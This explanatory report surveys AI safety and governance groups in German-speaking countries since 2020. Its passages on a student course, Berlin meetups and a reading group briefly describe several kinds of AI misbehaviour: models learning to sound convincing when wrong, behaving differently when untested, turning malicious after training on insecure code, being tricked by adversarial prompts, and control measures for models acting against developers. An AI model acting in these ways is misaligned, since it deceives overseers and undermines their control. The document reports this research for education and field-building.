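# AI safety and governance organizations in Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland since 2020

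## Which organizations are meant, and how things stood in 2020

Since 2020 a small set of organizations in Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland has worked on the severe risks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring. Some are associations (*Vereine*), which seven people can register and whose members elect the board. One of these is Effective Altruism Germany, a non-profit that acts as the contact point for a nationwide community. Students run groups at several universities. Think tanks, such as KIRA in Berlin, which works on AI policy, write proposals for ministries and parliaments. Research institutes, notably in Tübingen and Saarbrücken, study the technical side. Some of these groups also pressed for new public bodies, above all a German AI security institute, which the federal government decided in June 2026 to set up. Companies that build AI and the much larger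 field of digital policy are related but not included here.

### The basic terms

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch 2026) describes a public debate in Germany in 2026 over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the country's financial system. Measuring how well such a model can break into a bank's computers, before criminals find out, is AI safety work.

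Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm as severe as many deaths or the breakdown of a society, including human extinction. Examples given at a workshop of Bielefeld University's Zentrum für interdisziplinäre Forschung (Centre for Interdisciplinary Research) were AI systems that hijack critical infrastructure or release new types of viruses. Neither has happened, so nobody can estimate their likelihood from past cases, and scientists disagree widely about it.

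The discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015) had already argued in German that people should take risks of such magnitude very seriously even if the probabilities were low. This kind of claim rests on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths comes to eight million deaths on average, more than most disasters that governments prepare for would cause. The weak spot is the probability, which is a matter of judgement because there are no past cases to count. A sceptic who puts it at one in a billion gets an average of eight deaths.

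Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it counts AI risk among its main causes. Outside AI, for example, the Effective Altruism Foundation, an EA organization with Swiss roots, launched a ballot initiative on development aid in the city of Zurich. According to the foundation, the city's yearly development aid budget was to rise from 3 to 8 million dollars as a result, and the city was to allocate it based on scientific research on cost-effectiveness. People who compare causes in this way tend to look for problems with high stakes and few people working on them. Around 2020, many of them saw catastrophic risk from AI as such a problem.

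Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. SAIGE, short for Safe AI Germany, runs an incubator programme, professional support and events meant to steer German talent towards AI safety. Field-building groups often have ties to EA, but *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a plan for linking such groups across Europe from Zurich, treats these ties as optional. The groups' results are hard to measure because an organizer can count the participants of a course but seldom knows which of them would have found the subject without it.

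### "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI"

Most German researchers and officials instead speak of trustworthy AI (*vertrauenswürdige KI*), the usual German and EU label for research on reliable, fair and explainable AI, mostly without reference to catastrophic risk. The *Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ZVKI)* is a typical case. The think tank iRights.Lab runs it with support from the federal ministry for consumer protection, and set it up with the Free University of Berlin and two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's big applied research organization. The centre informs the public about AI questions that matter to consumers and develops tools for evaluating and certifying AI.

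Trustworthy AI researchers and AI safety researchers differ mainly in which failures they worry about. A trustworthy AI researcher studying a bank's lending software will ask whether it turns down women more often than men with the same income, and whether the bank can explain a refusal to the customer. An AI safety researcher is more likely to study the model behind a chatbot, and to ask whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, or whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Both study robustness, since both want to know what a system does when someone attacks it.

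An organization's name is a poor guide to whether it belongs in this report. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an institute with "AI safety" in its title, but its research subjects fall mostly outside this report's scope. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* lists them as attack-proof and robust AI, secure data exchange, and the foundations of trustworthy AI.

The federal government had drawn a similar line in its first AI strategy (Bundesregierung, 2018). The strategy distinguished "strong" AI, the idea that AI systems can match or even exceed human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves particular practical problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government based its policy on weak AI, in which it included fields from machine proofs and expert systems to pattern recognition and robotics. The strategy also called for protection against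 manipulation and misuse of AI, and for anticipating future risks as far as possible. But its definition excluded systems with broad, human-level abilities, which are the subject of most arguments about catastrophic risk.

The two vocabularies have since moved closer. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the center's head, Antonio Krüger, represents Germany in the work on the International AI Safety Report. The report is an annual review by international scientists of general-purpose AI, its risks and the methods for making it safe. No such role existed in 2020.

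### The German-speaking scene around 2020

German AI research was strong and due to receive more money. In its 2018 strategy, the government planned to spend about 3 billion euros by 2025, create at least 100 additional professorships and build a network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs. The OECD later reviewed German AI policy and put research first among the country's strengths, with a publication record among the best in the world. It found that industry was much slower to adopt the technology.

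In October 2020 a commission of inquiry of the Bundestag, the German parliament, delivered its report on AI. According to Röspel (2020), writing for the Social Democrats in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, 38 members of parliament and outside experts had worked for two years on the report, which runs to more than 800 pages. In December the government revised its AI strategy. The stated aim of the revision, *Fortschreibung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2020), was to strengthen Germany in international competition over AI research, development and use. The OECD lists the pandemic, environmental sustainability and climate protection among the revision's new emphases, and records that the budget later rose to 5 billion euros.

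Outside government and the universities, the critics came largely from Berlin's digital-rights scene and spoke about harms that people could already observe. In 2018 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, asked people to donate their credit reports so that it could examine how Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau, scores consumers. Fanta and Kurz (2018), in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, criticized the government for extolling the benefits of AI, above all for German business, and for wanting to open public data to commercial use. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy, lists IT security, internet surveillance and changing patterns of employment among its subjects in *About us*.

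Even these groups had limited access. The OECD found that when the government consulted on AI, it usually gave the seats to the "social partners", meaning employers and trade unions, while the rest of civil society had only a marginal role. A newcomer who wanted to discuss human extinction would have had even less access.

The public was less hesitant about the subject. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a press release from the digital industry's association, reports a representative survey of 1,004 people in Germany. One in five believed that machines would take over the world, and one in four expected that AI would not work. Answering a survey takes little effort and shows little about how seriously anyone took the prospect, but the idea was plainly familiar.

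Hardly any organization worked on it. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which by then focused on preventing extreme suffering in the far future, had worked in Basel and Berlin but moved its headquarters and team of six to London in 2019. In March 2020, its research body took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (2020).

The foundation had also coordinated the EA community in the German-speaking countries until 2018, and it later conceded that it should have done more to smooth the national handover. Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn documented the situation after the handover. Between February and May 2020, their network interviewed the coordinators of every local EA group it knew of in Germany and found 25 groups with around 150 active members in total. Six groups were unsure whether they would survive, often because their most active people had left for jobs. Only one person in Germany had a paid post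 as an organizer, mostly for Berlin.

AI was not the main interest of these groups either. The most common topics were animal suffering and rationality, and only eight of the 25 groups mentioned even those. The interviewers asked open questions and warned that they had probably undercounted, so the figures are rough. With a little advertising to computer science students, a talk on AI could draw about 80 people, far more than a general introduction to EA. But almost nobody had the job of building on that interest.

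An early exception was *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), the Austrian parliament's two-page foresight note for its members. It raised the possibility that AI systems would learn so fast that individual and political control would appear impossible, but it did not come from an organization devoted to the problem.

*Jessica Pu Wang*, the Foresight Institute's introduction to its own fellow, the founder of SAIGE, makes the same point about Germany more sweepingly. The institute writes that before 2026 the country "lacked a dedicated home for AI safety talent and research". That is too harsh on the groups others started between 2020 and 2026, but it fits the other evidence about 2020.

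### Models, lawmakers and institutes

Much of what these organizations later tried to influence depends on the legal definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not software that only reads X-rays. During the 2023 negotiations, most people used the term "foundation model" for roughly the same thing. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable GPAI models may cause.

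The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend the draft, and it becomes law only when both accept the same text. In the Council, a law such as the AI Act needs the votes of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of that population, so it can block a law together with a few other large states, though not alone. This gives anyone who wants to influence the AI Act a good reason to approach a ministry in Berlin. Austria also has a vote. Switzerland is not an EU member, so groups in Zurich have no government of their own in the Council.

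An AI security institute (AISI) is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises the government; some countries say "safety" in place of "security". It is not a regulator. If its staff find that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, they can tell ministers, but they cannot fine the company or take the model off the market. In the EU, other authorities hold those powers, including the Commission's AI Office for GPAI models. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual argument for this separation, that developers will cooperate more openly with a body that does not police them. KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's public lobby register, likewise asks for an independent scientific institute. But such an institute depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it wants to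 test, unless the law gives it a right of access. Germany's institute, DE-AISI, started work under this kind of mandate, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported on 31 August 2026.

### From 2020 to 2026

The association and its Berlin community, the university groups, the Zurich group and the research clusters in Tübingen and Saarbrücken formed gradually during the same years as the political events in the table.

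| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The Center on Long-Term Risk takes its new name in London |
| December 2020 | The German government revises its AI strategy |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 to 2024 | Germany's dispute over foundation models in the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Germany and other states declare in Seoul that they will support AI safety institutes |
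| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2024 to 2026 | The campaign for a German AI security institute, with KIRA among those asking for one |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that GPAI providers can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties |
| January 2026 | SAIGE begins its work |
| 8 June 2026 | Germany's National Security Council decides to establish DE-AISI |
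| 31 August 2026 | The German government formally announces the institute |

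## Effective Altruism Germany and the AI Safety Berlin community

In early 2020 Germany had one paid organizer for effective altruism. The national association, Effective Altruism Germany (EA Germany), had five employees by September 2023 and four by the end of 2024. By then it had also looked into several AI safety projects but had not started any. Manuel Allgaier, a former director, now works on AI Safety Berlin, a separate network that holds meetups for people who work on AI safety or are curious about it.

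### The national association

German effective altruists founded EA Germany in 2019 as Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (Network for Effective Altruism Germany) and renamed it in 2022. A volunteer board oversees it. At first it was one of several bodies with overlapping roles. From 2020 to 2022 a national organizer worked independently of it, on a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's international support organization. Effektiv Spenden, which passes donations on to charities, ran the German website. An older charity in Berlin, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, had a very similar name and is no longer active. Sarah Tegeler and Patrick Gruban became co-directors in autumn 2022, and their strategy for 2023 listed this history of "double structures" as a weakness.

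CEA grants paid for the new team, which grew for a year and then shrank. The figures below come from that strategy, from *EA Germany's Mid-Year Update 2023* (Tegeler and Gruban, 2023), and from EA Germany's report on 2024. Two half-time posts count as one full-time equivalent (FTE).

| | December 2022 | September 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | Two co-directors, one part-time operations associate | Five people, 4 FTE | Four people, 2.7 FTE |
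| Local groups | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Applications per introductory course | – | Over 100 at the peak | 40 to 45 |
| Staff on outside funders' grants | – | 13 | 12 |

EA Germany attributed the cut to tight funding, difficulty finding communications staff and a lack of promising opportunities for its general work. Its communications manager was also on sick leave throughout 2024. The local groups were more stable, with more than 300 regular participants in both 2023 and 2024. This was about twice the number Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn found in 2020, though the counts may define "active" differently.

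EA Germany expected to spend about €360,000 on its core activities in 2024, excluding its annual conference and the salaries it handles for others. Most of the money came from CEA and from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of EA causes, whose grant reached the association through Effektiv Spenden. Private donors and service fees added a little. EA Germany did not have the reserves to operate past March 2025 if CEA stopped funding it, and even a smaller grant could have left a gap of up to €74,000, about a fifth of core spending. It evidently kept operating, since it published a new strategy in April 2025 and had a new director in 2026.

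Most of EA Germany's programmes would suit any cause. Its introductory course teaches newcomers the ideas of effective altruism over several weeks. A career programme helps people plan a move into work they think does more good, and staff also held about 160 one-on-one career conversations in the first half of 2023. Organizers of local groups were offered retreats and monthly calls.

The association also acts as an employer for people funded from abroad. A foundation in London, for example, cannot easily put a grantee in Munich on a German payroll, so EA Germany does this and keeps 6 percent of the grant for its costs. It similarly holds grants and pays bills for local groups.

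EAGxBerlin, a three-day conference, is by far the largest event. CEA funds and supports it, while local organizers choose the programme and decide whom to admit. More than 400 Germans came in September 2022, and about 500 people from all countries came in 2024. Over 500 people had registered for the October 2025 conference before applications closed, according to its web page, *EAGxBerlin 2025*. *EAGxBerlin 2026* advertised more than 600 participants for 13 to 15 November.

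The 2025 organizers estimated that such conferences cost €500 to €1,000 per person and asked most guests for a voluntary €120. At that rate, a weekend for 500 people would cost €250,000 to €500,000, which may be about as much as the association's core work costs in a year.

Under the strategy for 2025, EA Germany handed the running of its introductory course and the regular support for local groups to CEA. Applications had fallen, attendance at the monthly call for group organizers had dropped from about fifteen people to fewer than ten, and only 16 people had come to the last organizers' retreat. EA Germany wanted to concentrate on fewer, more committed people, and it looked for new ones among scholarship holders of the *Begabtenförderwerke*, the organizations that support gifted students in Germany.

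Niels Doehring, who had worked as a neuroscientist and organized EAGxBerlin 2025, took over as the association's director from Tegeler in 2026. Gruban had already left. Doehring and Milli, an organizer of the Berlin group, invited the community to an evening about the new director's plans, which they said would include more in-person events in Berlin. This departs from the association's first strategy, in which Tegeler and Gruban had remarked that many national EA organizations mainly serve the capital or a few nearby places, and that Germany's team and organizers were scattered across the country. Berlin is the obvious place for frequent events, but small groups in other cities will probably see less of the national association than they did in 2023.

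### How much of the work concerned AI

Very little of Effective Altruism Germany's spending went directly to AI safety. The association's reports do not break down spending by cause, so the share can only be estimated from its programmes.

The 2023 strategy contained no AI programme. A reader called Konstantin suggested camps on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and local versions of a well-known AI safety course. Gruban and Tegeler replied that they first wanted to develop a way to measure impact and would then rank such ideas. By September 2023 their next steps included AI safety field-building, but only as something to monitor, and they planned no action of their own before the last quarter.

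In 2024, EA Germany considered approaching professionals who might switch to AI safety, running a website and newsletter on the subject, offering an introductory course, and holding events on single causes. It started none of these because it "did not find a good fit", but offered its notes to anyone who wanted to try. In 2025, it decided to promote the full range of EA causes more strongly, including animals and global health as much as AI.

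Funding may have contributed to this. The Open Philanthropy grant came from the part of the funder that works on global health and wellbeing, not the part that funds AI work, though EA Germany did not give this as a reason. It did acknowledge that it had spread a small team over too many experiments in 2024, which left it poorly placed to start a new AI programme.

Its indirect help to AI safety was more substantial. In 2023 it employed 13 people for outside funders, whose fields included AI safety. In 2024 it employed Max Räuker, who worked on a field-building project in AI governance, and held the money for ML4Good Germany, which runs training camps in AI safety. The conference also drew some people to the subject. After EAGxBerlin in 2024, a software developer who had planned to stay in that line of work reported being persuaded to try technical AI safety research, though people often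 drop plans they make at a conference.

All this makes EA Germany useful to AI safety mainly as a payroll office and a meeting place.

### What the collapse of FTX did

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month Tegeler and Gruban drafted their first strategy. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's largest donors, mainly through a grant-making body called the FTX Future Fund. A commenter on *FTX FAQ*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, cited an August 2022 estimate that the fund would supply $262 million of that year's $741 million in EA funding, or 35 percent. The estimate predates the collapse, so recipients could probably keep less than that.

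The fund's staff resigned on 11 November, writing in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that paid for them. Open Philanthropy then announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new commitments in several areas, including the growth of the EA community, which is EA Germany's work. The pause was meant to last a month or two, but it came just as the association was trying to expand.

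EA Germany depended on CEA for funding, so the collapse hurt it mostly indirectly. Tegeler and Gruban listed both "one funder" and an unclear financial future as threats. In December 2022, funding for two further posts had been promised but was not final. The clearest loss was a paid community builder for Berlin, a post the association cancelled for lack of money after holding a hiring round. CEA had never guaranteed the funding. After the collapse it had less to spend, and it thought another salary would do more good in a country or region with fewer paid staff than Germany. Volunteers continued to run the Berlin group.

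The collapse seems to have limited the association's growth more than it reduced its size. The team still reached 4 full-time equivalents in 2023, and funding was only one of the reasons it shrank in 2024.

The effect on its reputation is harder to judge. Tegeler and Gruban listed ways the German community might fail and scored each from one to five for likelihood and impact. They gave a decline in EA's image a three for likelihood, higher than any other risk, but only a two for impact. Events over the next months supported the low impact score. The association gained 35 members in 2023, reaching 108, and the introductory course received a record number of applications that year. Applications fell by more than half in 2024, but that was more than a year after the collapse and could have many causes.

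Members and applicants already liked effective altruism, so their views don't show what everyone else thought. But EA Germany believed in 2025 that few people outside its inner circle knew what it was, so it had little public reputation to lose.

### AI Safety Berlin

AI Safety Berlin describes itself as a network of Berliners in research, policy and field-building. Allgaier, its most visible organizer, formerly directed EA Germany, the city's EA group and EAGxBerlin 2022. The other hosts, Guy, Alex, Trevor and Julian, mostly sign invitations with only their first names. By early 2025 the network was holding open meetups with a talk, announcements from anyone who had one, and small-group discussions until late in the evening.

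The talks assume some interest but no expertise. At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup* in early 2025, Markov, a Berlin researcher with the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (Centre for AI Safety), spoke about recent developments; the event page lists 43 attendees. In March the group discussed new research on emergent misalignment, as announced in *Berlin AI Safety Meetup March 2025* (GuyP, 2025). Scientists had trained a language model to write insecure code, and it then also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Markov returned in April with a talk on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone might misuse it, it might pursue goals its makers did not intend, or people might hand over one decision after another, each of which could look sensible at the time, until they no longer controlled the systems their society depends on.

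On coworking days, people bring their own work, eat lunch together and sometimes hear a talk. AI Safety Berlin has rented desks in several places, including Machwerk, a shared office for freelancers and social entrepreneurs. Fifteen people came to its *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace* in Kreuzberg, where it offered to buy the €29.75 day passes for people who did not want to pay themselves. Later coworking days took place at the Cambridge Innovation Center, an office building in the east of the city.

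In June 2025 the network organized a larger event, the *AI Futures Forum*, with BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety. According to the invitation, "AI Middle Powers" like Germany need strong communities as much as San Francisco, London or Brussels do. The day began with talks of one to three minutes. Participants then split into groups on technical safety, policy and building the field, and had the afternoon free for topics of their own. According to the event page, 76 people attended.

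The largest of these events, *Getting European AI Right*, took place in 2026 at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin. AI Safety Berlin co-hosted it with the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student group that organizes debates and research on AI governance. It was about *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe has by that year lost too much economic and political weight to pay for its welfare systems or defend its values. Two of its co-authors, Philip Fox of the think tank KIRA and Maximilian Negele, answered questions. The event page lists 206 participants.

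The event registration site lists these numbers as people who "went", but it is unclear whether anyone counted attendees at the door. Adding the numbers together could count regulars more than once, because they may have come to all three events. *Europe 2031* is largely about Europe's decline as an economic and political power, so some of the 206 may have been more interested in that than in AI safety, and the host school had public policy students on site. Attendance also does not show what people did afterwards, such as changing jobs or starting a research project.

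The attendance counts show that the organizers can fill a room and that people will spend a whole day on the subject. Turnout of this size was not quite new, since a single talk on AI could already draw as many people in 2020 as the forum did. By 2025, however, attendees had another gathering to go to the following month.

### Who works from Berlin

*An EA's guide to Berlin*, which the city's EA organizers wrote for visitors after the 2023 conference, estimated that 200 to 260 people there were generally interested in EA and that 50 to 60 worked in an EA organization or were similarly involved. The first figure is a share of the members of a chat group, and the second starts from the roughly 50 members of Teamwork, a shared office that Effektiv Spenden runs in the district of Wedding. Both figures cover all causes, so the number working on AI must have been lower.

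Many of Berlin's EA professionals work remotely for organizations elsewhere, according to the guide, and Markov's post with a French centre is consistent with this. Guy, the AI Safety Berlin organizer, works with the SL5 Task Force on protecting future AI models from theft. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale by the American think tank RAND. A company at this level could withstand the most powerful attackers, such as the best-equipped states. Guy presented the work to AI Safety Berlin at a meetup in the offices of the software company Thoughtworks.

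The task force reasons that a thief who copies a very capable model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies have some commercial reason to prevent this, but the task force doubts that market pressure will produce good enough protection in time, so it draws up plans and prototypes in advance.

The Foresight Institute has a more permanent presence. In *Today is a big day for Foresight*, Royes announced the opening of two "AI Nodes", work sites for AI in science and safety, in San Francisco and Berlin. Royes manages the Berlin node. At an open house, the institute promised its own computing equipment on site and presented the projects it would support in 2026. The event page lists 69 visitors. AI Safety Berlin rents its desks at the Cambridge Innovation Center, right next to the node, so people from both groups can easily meet.

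Other groups hold one-off events in Berlin. In April 2026, for example, SAIGE invited Tilman Räuker, co-director of Pivotal Research, to speak there about what new AI safety researchers need.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

Both of these international campaign groups have reached Germany, though PauseAI's activity is better documented there. PauseAI lists Germany among the thirteen countries where it organized protests in May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul. Its German branch joined the Bundestag's lobby register on 28 January 2026. The register entry, *PauseAI Germany* (2026), describes it as a citizens' movement and gives an address in Halle, in eastern Germany. In Berlin, PauseAI supporters advertised their second meeting for 12 May 2026, to discuss strategy and possible partners.

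PauseAI mainly demands a ban under international law on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It would lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly approved. In the register entry *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), PauseAI also asks for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the authority's permission to train any system above certain technical thresholds, and independent examiners would test systems before release. PauseAI wants the German government to push for such an agreement in the EU and the United Nations.

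This goes much further than an AI security institute, which has no power to forbid anything. It also requires much more cooperation between states. If the United States or China refused to join a ban, many of the leading developers could carry on, which is presumably why the group also asks for international means of checking compliance. Setting the thresholds would also be difficult, because officials would have to do it before anyone knew exactly what the next system could do.

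There is less evidence of ControlAI's activity in Germany. In 2026 Ben Balde of ControlAI came to one of the Berlin coworking days to present its campaign to prevent human extinction from AI. According to the invitation, AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, the campaign had the support of more than 100 British lawmakers and was "now expanding to Germany", the United States and Canada. Thirty-two people signed up for the event. ControlAI had thus begun to look for support in Germany, but a talk to people who already worry about AI is not evidence that it had won over members of the Bundestag.

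## University groups and Safe AI Germany

Outside Berlin, students organize much of Germany's AI safety activity in their spare time. Their groups teach newcomers the basics over about two months, read research papers together and sometimes help people with a first project. At least two of these groups have become inactive. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), which the mathematician Jessica Pu Wang founded in January 2026, aims to build a national organization that will last longer than one generation of students.

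### How a group works

Newcomers usually start with a course of about eight weeks. Organizers rarely have to design their own, because BlueDot Impact publishes an AI alignment course online. In autumn 2025, TAISI, a student group in Toronto, taught from a syllabus it described as almost a copy of BlueDot's.

In the first week, participants learn how large language models work. These models, which underlie chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and they write an answer by repeating that prediction. This procedure does not ensure that the answer is true or harmless, so the second week introduces alignment as a separate problem.

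The third week covers a common remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that score highly. Another AI can also do the comparing. Both approaches reward answers that look good to the judge, so a model can learn to sound convincing when it is wrong. This problem gets worse as the work becomes harder to check, which is the subject of week four, "scalable oversight". One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

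Week five covers robustness, unlearning and control. A robust model follows its rules even when users try to trick it. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, for example how to make a virus more infectious. Control means taking precautions that should work even if the model is acting against its developers, such as having a weaker but more trusted model check its code before anybody runs it.

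In week six, participants study mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what the individual parts of a network compute. Week seven covers technical governance, such as how an outside inspector could tell whether a company had trained a larger model than it declared. In the last week, participants discuss how they could contribute to the field, so the course partly serves to recruit people into it.

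The weekly meetings are short and undemanding. *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, a plan for the first meeting of a similar group, allows five minutes for what people expect from the course, five for a survey, five for what AI can and cannot do, ten for reading and discussion, and fifteen for what "artificial general intelligence" and intelligence itself might mean. The eight-week course in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has no homework. That probably helps busy students to stay, but ten minutes is too short to take in a difficult research paper.

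People who want to go further can join a paper reading group. Zurich AI Safety recommends finishing an introductory course before joining its *Paper Reading Group*, because it expects everyone in the discussions to know the main terms.

Twenty-three people attended BLISS Berlin's *BLISS Reading Group* on 12 January 2026 to discuss a 2022 paper. In the paper, researchers at Redwood Research, an American AI safety organization, tried to make a language model that would never describe injuries. People and another model searched for prompts that made it fail, and the researchers then trained it on those failures. After this training, testers with special software could still find new ways to trick the model, but they needed 26 minutes instead of 13.

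Supervised research projects, the next step after reading groups, are much harder to organize because beginners need someone experienced enough to notice when a question is too large or has already been answered. Jonathan Mannhart, who runs a local group in Germany, wrote in support of SAIGE that there is often a gap between a reading group and changing someone's career. Frankfurt AI Safety tried to narrow this gap with projects from April to December 2026, in which members could replicate published research or test AI models for safety failures.

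### Groups in Germany and Austria

*In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory from AISafety.com, rates how active each group is. The ratings here date from 30 March 2026.

| Group | Rating | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Aachen | Very active | Student-led courses, hackathons and discussions |
| AI Safety Berlin | Very active | Talks and meetups, usually monthly |
| Frankfurt AI Safety | Very active | Meetings every two weeks, open to everyone |
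| AI Safety Tübingen | Very active | Student-led talks and a reading group |
| AI Safety Saarland | Active | Student-led events and research projects |
| Vienna AI Alignment Group | Semi-active | Network for professionals in Austria |
| Munich AI Alignment (MAIA) | Inactive | Intended as a hub for research, coworking and reading |
| AI Safety Würzburg | Inactive | Student-led |

A small group can have a high rating. AI Safety Aachen has 47 members on the events website Meetup, though some people may take part without joining there. MAIA's entry on the EA Forum lists no upcoming events, which is consistent with the directory.

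Few of the groups give a founding date. One that does, AI Safety Saarland, held its first event in autumn 2025, a talk by Jan Kirchner, a researcher at Anthropic. For its *Semester Kickoff* on 16 April 2026, 78 people registered to hear researchers from DFKI, the security research centre CISPA and a local company. One question for the panel was whether keeping a human in the loop is enough or is "just safety theater". In June the group held an *AI Security Afternoon* with four short research talks.

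Bonn's effective altruism group, EA Bonn, announced a spin-off to read and discuss AI safety papers about every two weeks. The Lamarr Institute, which does AI research, invited people to a one-hour discussion on 12 May, in Bonn and by video (*AI Safety Reading Group*, 2026). The topic was an Anthropic paper on automating research into how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The institute's reading group may be the one EA Bonn announced.

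Elsewhere people meet under other names. In Potsdam, 44 people registered for *AI Safety*, a 2026 evening event at the Hasso Plattner Institute that began with an introduction by students. In Karlsruhe, rationalists (members of a community interested in clear reasoning, which overlaps with EA) used to meet weekly but now meet only during an international series of meetups. They advise anyone who wants more meetups to organize one.

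The basic difficulty of a student group is that its organizers soon leave. A German master's degree usually takes two years. A student who takes the introductory course in the first semester might help teach it in the second and run the group in the third, but will be writing a thesis in the fourth. This leaves the student only about six months in charge before someone else has to take over. If nobody does, the group loses its contacts and perhaps its money, because funders often support individual organizers. The founder of AI Safety Aachen, for example, has received two such grants.

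Success can make the problem worse, since a group's most committed members are the most likely to leave for a fellowship abroad. It is unclear whether this happened in Munich and Würzburg, but by 2020 the survival of several EA groups in Germany was already in doubt because members had left for jobs.

### Safe AI Germany

Wang decided to start SAIGE in December 2025, after working at the research institute Epoch AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. SAIGE says it aims to move "beyond volatile student initiatives" and create a stable national organization. This could serve cities without a group, spare local organizers some administration and help professionals, who may not want to join a student club. The plans also included a national retreat for group leaders every six months.

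SAIGE's main programme, a research incubator, came from a student initiative. Manon Kempermann had run an incubator at AI Safety Saarland, which she founded, and she led a national version for SAIGE. According to *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, participants began with an intensive two-week introduction, which people with enough background could skip. They then spent about eight hours a week on a project with a mentor and presented their work at set points. The programme ran online from April to July 2026 to suit the German semester.

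SAIGE reported 69 "mentorship applications" for this first round and accepted 22 (32 percent). These came from people offering to mentor a project, not from students who wanted to take part. The deadline for mentors was 26 February, while participants could apply from 2 to 22 March and were still doing so when SAIGE published the figure on 15 March. The 69 applications therefore indicate how many people were willing to mentor, some of them probably outside Germany since the incubator was online, rather than how many Germans wanted to enter the field.

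The launch on 4 March drew nearly 300 registrations. BlueDot Impact's *Launch* (2026) describes it as a one-hour video call with a fifteen-minute introduction and three rounds of conversation in small groups. Anyone in Germany or elsewhere could register with little commitment, so the later events give a better idea of steady interest. SAIGE's first in-person event, *Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), had 85 attendees in Berlin in April. Twenty people registered for its more specialized online talk in June, *Physics-Informed Research for Ambitious AI Safety*.

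SAIGE also helped new local groups with basic infrastructure. In February it named Frankfurt, Bonn and Kassel as the next cities, but by mid-March Nuremberg had replaced Kassel. Frankfurt's "very active" rating at the end of March is a good sign, although it is hard to say how much SAIGE contributed.

### The money and the first cohort

In March 2026 Wang was still paying for SAIGE herself, and the rest of the team were mostly volunteers. She had asked for donations on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects. Projects there receive nothing until they raise a minimum sum, and at Wang's request Manifund lowered SAIGE's minimum from $50,000 to $5,000. Many field-builders left enthusiastic comments, but several said their donations were small. One supporter, Marcel Steimke, saw the appeal as a way to give SAIGE enough time to convince larger funders.

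Around October, Wang wrote that Johannes Koch had joined her after six months in which she was the only full-time worker. It is unclear who pays for Koch's post. The Foresight Institute lists a 2026 fellowship for Wang's work on SAIGE, without giving an amount, and mentions plans for a residential programme in Berlin.

The incubator took place, but it is also unclear what its first participants went on to do. A few months would be too short to judge, because people may finish a degree before they look for a job. Any later results will need careful interpretation, because SAIGE counts short contracts, new non-profits and unpaid work such as educational talks as successes, as well as permanent research jobs. A participant who gives one talk and then takes an unrelated job could therefore count as a success.

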